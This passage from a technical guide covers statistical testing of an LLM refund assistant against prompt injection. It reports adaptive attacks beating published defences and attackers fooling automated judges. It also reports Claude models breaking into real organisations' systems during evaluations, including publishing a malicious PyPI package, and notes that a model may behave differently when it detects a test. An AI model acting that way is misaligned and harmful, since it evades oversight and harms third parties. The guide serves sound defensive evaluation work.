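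The attack results in the table come from 80 AgentDojo cases, and the share of ordinary tasks completed comes from the full AgentDojo set. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, where it ran on MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The median number of queries excludes cases where the search failed.

| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
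|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74.2% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73.2% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39.2% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 58.8% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 57.7% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73.2% |

The other four defences did no better. Reinforcement learning attacks beat RPO 98% of the time, and gradient-based attacks beat it 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed in every case. The attack on Data Sentinel also got past the defence every time, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The adaptive search succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, whereas its developers had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks.

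In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because hundreds of them competed against a single run of the search. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed, and against MELON with one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% worked. The contest therefore produced a success rate of 0.4% or 100%, depending on whether one counts submissions or scenarios, so the retailer's plan has to define both an attempt and a success.

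Five of the defences in the table already let through 15% to 28% of fixed attacks, so the contrast between near zero and over 90% fits them less well. The results also depend on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence, so a team using only that test couldn't have told which defences helped. The adaptive search succeeded against the same model 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

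Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which make the agent plan before it reads untrusted text, because the study's attacks were bound to fail against them in most scenarios. The study is therefore evidence against relying on prompts, training and detectors, but not against relying on a limit in the code of the retailer's refund tool.

### Ordinary task success

An assistant that refused every refund would pass any injection test but fail at its job. The table shows a milder form of this problem. PIGuard resisted the search better than the other defences, but the agent completed only 39.2% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74.2% without it. If the refund assistant's completion rate fell by the same proportion, staff would have to take over nearly half of the emails it now handles.

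The retailer should measure how often the assistant completes ordinary tasks, with and without an attack in progress. When an honest customer forwards a document that contains planted instructions, the assistant should ignore the instructions and still deal with the broken kettle. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) counts it as a failure if an agent detects the attack but doesn't finish the user's task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a measure of how often the agent asks a person for approval. Without this measure, a defence that sent every refund to staff would look excellent.

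### Checking an automated judge

A simple program can score results that need no interpretation. For example, it can count refunds from the refund tool's log, which records whether the tool paid. Kurakin and colleagues designed their whole test to be scored by a program. The attacker had to make the agent call a particular tool with particular values, and the program compared the call with the target.

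Replies are harder to assess. Testers have to decide whether a sentence amounts to a false promise, and when there are thousands of replies, they often use another language model as the judge. Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges can be fooled like any other model. An automated attacker may learn to fool the judge instead of the target. In their tests against StruQ, the attacker got high scores by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it, so the researchers checked every successful attack by hand. In the contest, human judges ruled on appeals against the automatic scoring.

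Checking only the attacks that the judge marked as successful won't reveal the ones it missed. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 replies and marks 40 as harmful. Two people, who don't know the judge's verdicts, read those 40 and a random 200 of the other 960. They agree that 30 of the 40 are harmful and find 5 more among the 200. At that rate, the judge missed about 24 of the 960, so the true total is about 54. By this estimate, the judge was right on 96.6% of replies but missed 44% of the harmful ones. The retailer should measure false alarms and misses separately, and repeat the check whenever the judge or the style of attack changes.

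### The objection that real attackers have smaller budgets

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to beat. A retailer might object that its customers don't have that much computing power. The search also used information that a customer wouldn't see, such as the filter's confidence score.

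The reply is weaker than it sounds for the defences in the study. The median successful search against Spotlighting took 14 queries, or under half an hour of a customer's time at two minutes per email.

Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon in 100 invented scenarios, with Google's defences outside the model switched off. The strongest attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon. The model resisted it for 150 queries in 87% of scenarios, and for the full budget of up to 320 queries in 66%. When weaker Gemini models attacked, it resisted for 150 queries in all or nearly all scenarios. Three freely downloadable models did little better than these weaker attackers, succeeding in at most about 3% of scenarios. So a customer attacking this model with an ordinary tool would probably fail, at least for now.

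The attacker's budget hardly mattered against weaker targets. Kimi K3, a downloadable model, resisted even the weakest attacker in only 9% of scenarios. Attackers can also become more capable without spending more, as better models become cheap. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that two trained attackers improved against nearly every defence when given the larger training budgets their developers had recommended.

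The retailer can answer the objection by testing at two email budgets. The acceptance criterion should use the realistic budget, because it must match the attacker in the threat model. A second test with ten times as many emails would show how much safety margin remains. If the assistant loses 1 of 50 cases at 100 emails and 30 of 50 at 1,000, the retailer should expect it to lose far more often as soon as someone automates the attack.

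### Cost and independence

The plan's 50 cases need up to 5,000 emails, a quarter of the assistant's monthly volume, so the test might add a quarter to that month's bill from the provider, plus the cost of the attacking model. Writing all the emails by hand would take about 167 hours. The retailer could instead have a program attack all 50 cases, then ask people to attack the 10 that were hardest to break. It could run the full test when the model or a tool changes, and a fixed set of prompts between those changes.

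Preparing to test a system can take longer than testing it. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that broke several published defences and spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Giving outside testers a working copy of the system, with its documentation, avoids most of that work.

The people who built a defence know its likely weaknesses, so they should attack it first. But they want it to work, and may stop looking after a few failed attempts. The acceptance test should be run by someone else, whose pay and position don't depend on a pass. An outside tester needs enough access to find problems. When Anthropic hired METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents described below, the agreement covered transcripts from outside the period in question, and Anthropic allowed its staff to share confidential information. But the initial term was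 only eight weeks, and both sides had to agree to any extension.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

A test that attacks software can harm people outside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into fictional computers. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

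In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

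Anthropic found these incidents in 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The two organisations it had been able to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions, and the earliest, from April, went undetected for about three months. A fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August, after Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

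Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the tests as they ran, could have exposed the problem sooner. It also thought clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have prevented it. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, as is normal when testers want to measure what a model can do, so isolating the environment mattered more than it would in ordinary use.

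The refund assistant can't break into other companies with the tools it has, but a careless test could still send real money or real emails. The retailer should take these precautions:

- Connect the test copy to a dummy refund tool that records payments without making them.
- Fill the order database with invented customers, using email addresses from a domain reserved for testing, because a made-up address may belong to someone.
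- Block all outgoing connections except the one to the provider, then try to get out before the test starts.
- Give the test copy its own passwords, which don't work on the live system.
- Ask the provider for permission, since thousands of hostile emails could look like a real attack and get the retailer's account suspended.
- Have someone watch the logs during the test, with the authority to stop it.

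Each precaution makes the test copy slightly different from the live assistant. For example, a dummy refund tool might approve a refund that the real one would refuse. The retailer should use the same code to enforce limits in both tools and replace only the final step in the dummy, where the real tool moves the money.

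## What a test result proves and what it does not

The retailer's first round of testing on the isolated copy of the refund assistant is simpler than the 50-case test described above. Testers write 400 separate hostile emails and send each one once, to a fresh copy of the assistant. Six of them produce a wrongful refund, a success rate of 1.5%. The developers then add a filter that screens incoming emails. The testers send 400 more emails of the same kind, and none succeeds. The retailer and these results are invented.

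### The range around 1.5%

The 400 emails are a sample of all the similar emails that someone could send. Another 400 might have produced three refunds or ten. A 95% confidence interval is a range of underlying success rates that fit the result. The 95% means that if many teams ran such tests and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying rate.

The simplest formula, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly when successes are rare. If nothing succeeds, it gives a range from zero to zero. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every rate p for which:

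> (p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p) / n

Here p̂ is the observed rate (0.015), n is the number of attempts (400) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The right-hand side is the largest squared gap that chance could plausibly produce if p were the true rate. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses the same equation to define the ends of its intervals. Solving it gives:

> (p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

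For the retailer, this is (0.0198 ± 0.0128) / 1.0096, or 0.7% to 3.2%.

The retailer's guess that between 1% and 5% of hostile emails would succeed was reasonable but a little high. Even 3.2% is far below the roughly 17% at which refund fraud could cost as much as the lowest estimate for evasion of the card-fraud model. The test therefore gives no reason to change the order of the threats, provided real customers' emails resemble the testers'.

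### Fifty tries

A dishonest customer doesn't have to stop after one email. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, then:

> chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 50 tries, the chance of at least one refund is 1 − 0.985^50, or about 53%. At two minutes per email, 50 tries take the customer an hour and 40 minutes. Putting the two ends of the Wilson interval into the formula gives a range from about 30% to 80%.

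*Cortex* estimates this chance directly from the recorded attempts, by calculating how often a random selection of k of them would include a success. For 50 of the retailer's 400 attempts, the estimate is 55%. But after the second round, both methods estimate zero because there are no successes.

### What 0 of 400 leaves open

With no successes, the retailer can ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became implausible. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

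> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 400 attempts, the bound is about 0.75%. An attacker with 50 tries could then still have up to a 31% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.9925^50 = 0.31. To bring that chance below 5%, the retailer would need about 2,900 attempts with no successes.

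Published bounds can differ for the same counts because the methods differ. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, found no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios when software checked each action against a policy. It reports an upper limit of 1.58%, the top of a two-sided Wilson interval, whereas the rule of three gives 1.25%. The Wilson method would give the retailer a limit of 0.95%, so the retailer should name the method it used.

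Drug researchers use the rule of three for side effects that nobody has seen yet. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The retailer's testers looked only for refunds, so they would have missed an email that led the assistant to send a customer a fraudulent link.

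They should also check that all 400 attempts ran properly. An email that never reached the assistant because the server timed out didn't test the filter. *PACE* (2026), a paper on restricting what agents can do with their tools, reports the rate of technical failures separately and removes a result from its main table if that rate exceeds 5%.

### When attempts are not independent

Suppose the testers had written only 40 emails and made ten versions of each. Versions of the same email tend to succeed or fail together, so the 400 attempts would contain less information than they appear to. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics:

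> effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each email and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the retailer's 400 attempts are equivalent to about 210 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.75% to 1.4%, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts could be as high as 51%. If all ten versions always gave the same result, there would be only 40 independent attempts and the bound would be about 7%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation.

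*PACE* instead resamples whole groups of related attacks. A program draws groups at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the success rate many times to see how much it varies. This could work for the retailer's first round. In the second, every group contains zero successes, so every recalculation gives zero and the interval has zero width. *Cortex* cautions that such an interval is not evidence of certainty. The retailer would have to estimate ρ from the first round, where six successes give only a rough idea of its value.

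Attempts can also differ in difficulty. If six particular emails always worked and the other 394 never did, the average would still be 1.5%. A customer would then gain nothing by sending the same email 50 times, while anyone who had one of the six could get a refund every time. Sending each email several times would reveal this pattern. In a NIST report on statistical models for AI benchmarks, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate the difficulty of individual test items as well as the overall result.

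If an attacker learns from each reply, the calculation errs in the other direction, because later tries are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert, each based on the last reply, as one trial. By that standard, the retailer's planned test of 50 cases with up to 100 emails each has 50 trials, not 5,000. If the assistant failed in 2 of the 50 cases, it would meet the acceptance criterion, but the Wilson interval would run from about 1% to 14%. Even with no failures, the upper bound would be about 6%. The much stronger attack justifies the smaller number of trials, but the report must state what counts as a trial.

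Confusion over units also affects published results. In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a more harmful answer than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Kaur points out that we can calculate the rate per prompt from these figures, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

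### Emails written before the filter existed

The second-round emails were the same kind as the first, so the testers didn't design them to beat the filter. The filter probably stopped some of them. If the filter had made no difference and the six successes had fallen at random among all 800 attempts, all six would have landed in the first round only about one time in 65.

This result is evidence only about the emails tested. Customers will reword their emails to get past the filter, much as the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past other defences. No correction to the 0.75% bound can account for this, because the reworded emails come from a different population. The retailer needs to run a new test in which the attackers know about the filter.

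The result would be even weaker if the developers had built the filter by studying the six successful emails and the testers had then reused those emails.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

A confidence bound shows which rates remain plausible. Kaur, whose paper is a July 2026 preprint from APIsec Research Labs, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under two assumptions about the system:

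> likelihood ratio = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^n

Here p₁ is the rate of harmful outputs in a risky system, p₀ is the rate in an acceptable one, and n is the number of clean attempts. Multiplying the odds that the system is risky by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. In the table, p₀ is half of p₁.

| Standard of evidence | Clean prompts needed at a risky rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
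|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the system is risky | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A risky system would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cuts the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to meet all three standards at a rate of 1%. But 520 clean results give a likelihood ratio of only 0.77 for a rate of 0.1% against a rate of 0.05%. Someone who was 50% confident that the system was risky before the test would be 44% confident after it.

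The retailer's 400 clean attempts show the same contrast. The likelihood ratio for a rate of 1% against 0.5% is 0.13, which lowers a 50% belief in the higher rate to about 12%. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the ratio is 0.82, and a 50% belief in the higher rate falls only to 45%.

The standard should be stricter when a mistake would be worse. If releasing a risky system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two possibilities are equally likely before testing, Kaur calculates that 915 clean prompts are needed at a rate of 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%. The retailer could justify a low standard for £100 refunds and a much higher one for leaks of customer records. It probably can't meet the higher standard by sending emails, so it would need other evidence, such as proof that the assistant's account can open only one customer's order at a time.

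A single successful attack isn't always evidence for the higher of two possible success rates. One success in the retailer's 400 attempts would still favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by nearly four to one, because a 1% rate should produce about four successes. It would also show that the attack can work, a possibility that no number of failed attempts could rule out. One reproducible success is therefore stronger evidence about whether a flaw exists than a test with no successes.

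An attack is informative only if it works much more often against risky systems than against acceptable ones. If an attack campaign beats 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which cuts the odds that the system is risky to about a ninth. If the campaign beats 90% of both, the ratio is 0.1/0.1, or 1, and a failure leaves the odds unchanged. A failure also leaves them unchanged if the attack never beats any system, as with the fixed attack that Nasr and colleagues tried on GPT-5 Mini.

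The retailer should therefore try its attacks on a version of the assistant that it knows to be weak, such as one without the filter. It did this in its first round, and the emails succeeded only 1.5% of the time. These attacks are weak, so the failure of any one email is very little evidence that the assistant is robust.

### Testing those assumptions

The arithmetic is standard, as Kaur acknowledges, and the rule behind it dates from 1983. The prompt counts are less solid than they look, because they depend on several assumptions. The figure of 458 prompts for cutting the odds to a tenth at a 1% rate shows how much these matter:

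- If the acceptable rate were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, only 255 prompts would be needed, because the two systems would be easier to tell apart.
- If the prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the rough correction would raise the number to about 870.
- If an automated judge missed 44% of harmful replies, as in the earlier example, a true rate of 1% would look like 0.56% and the retailer would need 819.

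The calculation also considers only two possible rates, though the true one could lie between them or above both. The 90% and 10% success rates for attack campaigns are illustrative, and Kaur doesn't measure them for any real method. It's hard to measure how often an attack beats an acceptable system, because someone first has to establish that the system is acceptable.

A few hundred prompts without a failure can be good evidence against a common failure but are almost no evidence against a rare one. Correlated prompts and missed failures both weaken a clean result, but they don't undermine this main conclusion. The prompt counts are best used to reject a test that is too small before running it.

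### When two success rates can be compared

The retailer might also use attack success rates to choose between providers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all Microsoft employees, argue that such a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. They found that well-known jailbreak studies often fail to meet one of these conditions.

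One study compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, a freely downloadable model. GCG spent 500 steps optimising a string of characters to add to each harmful request, then generated one response. It succeeded on 31% of requests. Generation Exploitation varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It generated eight responses with each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model then picked the most promising one. This method succeeded on 89% of requests, and the study concluded that it was more effective.

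The 89% is the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% is based on a single response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 would be 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. If all requests were equally difficult, a 0.56% chance per response would be enough to produce the reported 89%.

When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with more samples, a single response succeeded only about 20% of the time under most settings, compared with 31% for GCG. Counting one response per request might therefore reverse the ranking, though the two figures come from separate experiments. A fairer comparison would give GCG 392 tries too, using the intermediate strings it produced.

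Repeating a plain harmful request can work about as often as a sophisticated attack. The researchers sent Llama 2 7B Chat harmful requests with no jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each, with the sampling set to be very random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 tries, although a different judge scored those results.

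The retailer could make the same mistake when comparing two providers' figures. Suppose one provider reports that 2% of single attempts succeed, and the other reports that 30% of attackers succeed within 50 attempts. If attempts are independent, 64% of attackers would succeed against the first provider within 50 attempts, more than twice the second provider's rate, even though the first reported the lower figure.

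Differences in goals can be just as misleading. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% for requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found that answering would clearly have broken the rules in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many asked whether the model could do something rather than asking it to do so. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about the model's safety.

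Even with identical attacks and goals, a judge may make different mistakes on different systems. The measured rate is:

> share of real successes the judge catches × true rate + share of failures it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate)

In an example from the same paper, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first system's successes and wrongly counts 16% of its failures as successes. For the second system, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, so the retailer should repeat its check of false alarms and misses for each provider.

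Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% when one of the researchers labelled the responses by hand. With one judge, the rate was 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. With another, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, partly because that judge marked refusals as harmful when they mentioned bombs.

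Some of the disagreement was about what counts as success. The simplest judge counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, while others checked whether the text could cause harm. Changing the cutoff on a five-point scale moved one judge's result from 4.6% to 1.3%. The hand labels came from one person and aren't definitive, but they are enough to show that a gap of a few percentage points between two published studies may be due entirely to differences between their judges. For this reason, *PACE* does not combine success rates from different benchmarks.

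### From the test to the live assistant

The testers chose the mix of attacks, and real attackers will use a different one. Suppose all six first-round successes came from the 40 emails with instructions in an attachment. The success rate would be 15% for those emails and 1.5% for all 400. If half of real attackers used attachments, the success rate in use would be 7.5%, five times the test result, even if the assistant had not changed. The retailer should report results for each type of attack, so that it can recalculate the overall rate once it knows from its logs what customers are sending.

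Kaur found that prompts from two popular safety benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled real questions to chatbots. Those questions were ordinary traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. No large public collection of real attacks seems to exist, so the retailer's best source of them may be its own mailbox.

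A result also applies only to the version that the testers attacked. Running the same 400 emails again after an update is a useful check, but Chouldechova and colleagues warn that repeating a procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If the developers have trained the new version on the test set, it may pass because it has learned those emails, so each test should include some new ones.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Claude stopped one of the accidental attacks described earlier once it concluded that the target was real. The retailer's model could do the opposite, taking less care with real customers than in tests. The retailer's test copy contains clues that could give the test away, such as invented customers with addresses from a domain reserved for testing.

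If the model recognised 90% of the test emails as tests and always behaved well when it did, the second round would contain only about 40 informative attempts, and the upper bound for real use would rise from 0.75% to about 7.5%. If it recognised all of them, the clean result would provide no evidence about real use. Kaur describes this problem but gives no measurements of how often it occurs, so the 90% is an illustration.

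The retailer can make the test copy look more realistic and compare the assistant's test replies with its replies to similar live emails. It should also keep checking refunds after release. NIST researchers wrote in March 2026 that evaluations before deployment are valuable but that the need to monitor systems in real use is growing.

### What common results support

A draft NIST guide to automated benchmarks recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested, according to Executive Gov. The table applies that advice to some common results. The entries for the refund assistant assume independent attempts unless noted otherwise.

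| Result | Strongest sentence it supports | Sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 400 single attempts succeed | Emails like these succeed about 1.5% of the time, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 3.2% | A dishonest customer has a 1.5% chance of getting a refund |
| 0 of 400 succeed after the filter is added | Emails like these succeed less than about 0.75% of the time, at 95% confidence | The filter stops prompt injection |
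| 0 of 400, from 40 emails in ten versions each | None of these 40 emails or their variations worked | The success rate is below 0.75% |
| 2 of 50 cases lost to adaptive attacks of up to 100 emails | This attack, with this budget, beats roughly 1% to 14% of such cases | Only 2 in 5,000 emails succeed |
| 0 of 520 prompts produce a harmful answer | The rate on prompts like these is below about 0.6%, at 95% confidence | Failures as rare as 1 in 1,000 don't happen |
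| One success that testers can reproduce | The assistant can be made to do this | The assistant often does this |
| One provider reports 2% and another 5%, with different tests | Each figure describes the provider's own test | The first provider's model is safer |
| A new model version passes the old test | The new version resists these particular attacks | The new version is more robust than the old one |

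## How to document the evidence

The test report has to explain what the team tested, how they tested it, and when the result stops applying, clearly enough for someone who wasn't involved to understand. In the retailer's test, for example, none of the 400 hostile emails produced a refund. Six months later, an auditor or a new manager may ask whether that result still holds. By then the provider may have updated the model, and the testers may have left.

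### What goes into a test report

These are the fields for the test of the refund assistant's filter. The entries are invented.

| Field | The retailer's entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System version and configuration | Versions of the model, instructions, filter and refund tool, with their settings | Without them, nobody can tell whether the result applies to the live assistant |
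| Claim | Emails of the kinds tested do not produce wrongful refunds | Otherwise people may cite the result for something else, such as the safety of customer data |
| Threat model | A dishonest customer with an email account and a past order | An employee or a supplier could do more |
| Attacker's budget | One try with each email, and no rewording after a failure | Real customers can try again |
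| Methods | 400 separate emails, not designed to beat the filter, each sent to a fresh copy | A weak attack can make a weak defence look strong |
| Attempts and successes | 0 of 400, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75% | "No successes" could also describe a test of ten emails |
| Judge error | None for refunds, which the refund tool logs; nobody graded the replies | An automated judge may miss harmful replies |
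| Effect on ordinary use | Not yet measured | A filter that blocked every email would get the same result |
| Untested threats | Emails written to beat the filter, fraudulent links, leaks of order records | Readers tend to assume that a test covered whatever the report omits |
| Testers' independence | Retailer's staff who did not build the filter | People rarely try hard to break their own work |
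| When the result lapses | After a relevant change, a new attack or an incident | An old result may describe a system that no longer exists |

The report should also explain what access the testers had. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box and white-box access from "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation and internal test results. The retailer's testers had black-box access to the provider's model and outside-the-box access to the retailer's own software, so they could find out why the refund tool rejected a request, but not why the model made the request.

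The team should keep the emails, replies and refund logs so that another tester can recalculate the result. The six emails that worked before the developers added the filter belong in a restricted file, because they may still work against other companies.

### Do practitioners want these fields?

Most of the fields also appear in the requirements for robustness audits that Owotogbe and colleagues published in October 2026. A test shows how a system behaved, whereas an audit is a judgement of whether all the available evidence supports a claim. The researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew 43 requirements from them. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement on a five-point scale, and 81.2% of the ratings indicated agreement.

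The best-supported requirement was that audit tools and procedures should fit the system's existing infrastructure (88.3% agreed), followed by checking the quality of test data (87.5%) and documenting risks, evidence and conclusions (86.7%). The least supported were deciding which stakeholders to involve according to their exposure to risk (71.9%) and using training methods that make the model more robust (73.4%). Support for independent review was fairly low at 75.8%, though only 3.9% disagreed and the rest were neutral.

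Two respondents pointed out that the list lacked a requirement on outside models, software and services. The researchers added one, which brought the total to 44, but nobody has rated it. For the refund assistant, this requirement may be the most important, because an auditor can't inspect the provider's model and should explain how that limits the conclusion.

High agreement is weak evidence here, since few people object to checking data or documenting their work. More than half the respondents (57%) were aged 18 to 24, and only a third had taken part in auditing or assessing robustness. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit, so it isn't known whether they improve audits. A team can still use them to check its report for omissions.

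### Model cards, system cards, audit reports and assurance cases

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Developers of large language models now publish much longer system cards. Audit reports and assurance cases are more useful than these cards for deciding whether to release an application, because they start from a particular claim.

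| Record | Usual author | What it contains | What the retailer still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developer | Intended uses, test results for different groups or conditions, known limits | Tests of the software and tools around the model |
| System card | The model's developer | Tests of abilities, safeguards and risks at release | Tests with its own instructions, data and tools |
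| Audit report | A reviewer, ideally independent | A judgement on whether evidence supports a claim | Updates after the system changes |
| Assurance case | The team responsible for the system | The claim, the argument for it and the evidence | Someone to look for flaws in the argument |

Despite its name, a system card mostly describes a model and the developer's own products, and it may cover more than one configuration. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic released a single model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with extra safeguards on Fable. A deployer who cites the card has to say which configuration it uses.

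Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months. They cover all its models and explain how abilities, threats and safeguards relate to one another, so they are closer to an assurance case than system cards are. But they deal with catastrophic risks, not smaller failures such as a wrongful £80 refund.

### What a deployer can learn from a system card

Suppose the refund assistant ran on Claude Opus 5. The prompt injection section of Anthropic's system card of 24 July 2026 covers external red teaming, then adaptive attacks on the model in coding, computer use and browser use.

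*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that in Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.2% of first attempts, down from 0.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer in that comparison. These results are good reasons for the retailer to put Opus 5 on a shortlist.

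The retailer can't use 2.0% as the success rate for its own assistant, because none of the three settings is a customer-service mailbox connected to a refund tool. A hostile instruction may look out of place in coding, for example, but a request for money is normal in the retailer's mailbox. The card also can't include text that customers typed into the retailer's own order records.

Test results also depend on which safeguards are in place. Unless the card specifies otherwise, Anthropic tested the final model with its safeguards on, and The Decoder reports that the near-immunity to injection applies in Anthropic's own software. For the earlier Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The retailer therefore needs to ask which safeguards come with the service it buys and test with exactly those.

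No attacks succeeded in the 129 browser test scenarios, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar ones. Anthropic's staff ran most of the evaluations in the card. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the retailer should file them as the supplier's evidence and keep its own tests separate.

### An assurance case for the refund assistant

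After the test, the retailer adds a £2,000 daily cap on automatic refunds. The refund tool enforces it, as it does the £100 limit. The team then makes this claim:

> Injected emails cannot cause more than £2,000 of loss a day.

"Loss" here means money that the assistant refunds wrongly without a member of staff approving it. The argument has two branches:

- Test: none of 400 hostile emails produced a refund after the developers added the filter.
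- Design:
  - The refund tool rejects any refund over £100 that staff have not approved.
  - It also rejects any automatic refund that would take the day's total above £2,000.
  - The assistant has no other way of paying out money.
  - Nobody can change either limit alone.

The test doesn't justify the word "cannot". Its result is consistent with 0.75% of hostile emails succeeding, and at that rate an attacker would need about 2,800 emails to get 21 refunds of £100 and exceed the limit. Writing them by hand would take 93 hours at two minutes each, but a program could send them from many addresses in a day. If a customer found wording that got past the filter and shared it, 21 people could take £2,100 with one email each.

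The design branch assumes the worst case, in which the model obeys every hostile email. With only the £100 limit, the assistant could pay out about £66,700 on an average day, by refunding £100 in response to each of 667 emails. With the cap, the tool rejects the 21st refund of £100, however skilled the attacker is and even after the provider changes the model.

This claim is also easier to check, because a tester can leave out the model and repeatedly request £100 from a dummy version of the tool. If the 21st request goes through, the claim is false.

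The test result still helps the retailer estimate how much it will lose on a normal day and how often attackers might reach the cap. Reaching the cap matters because later customers would then have to wait for staff. Genuine refunds count towards the £2,000 too, so fifty refunds of £40 could use it up, as could an attacker who wanted to disrupt the service.

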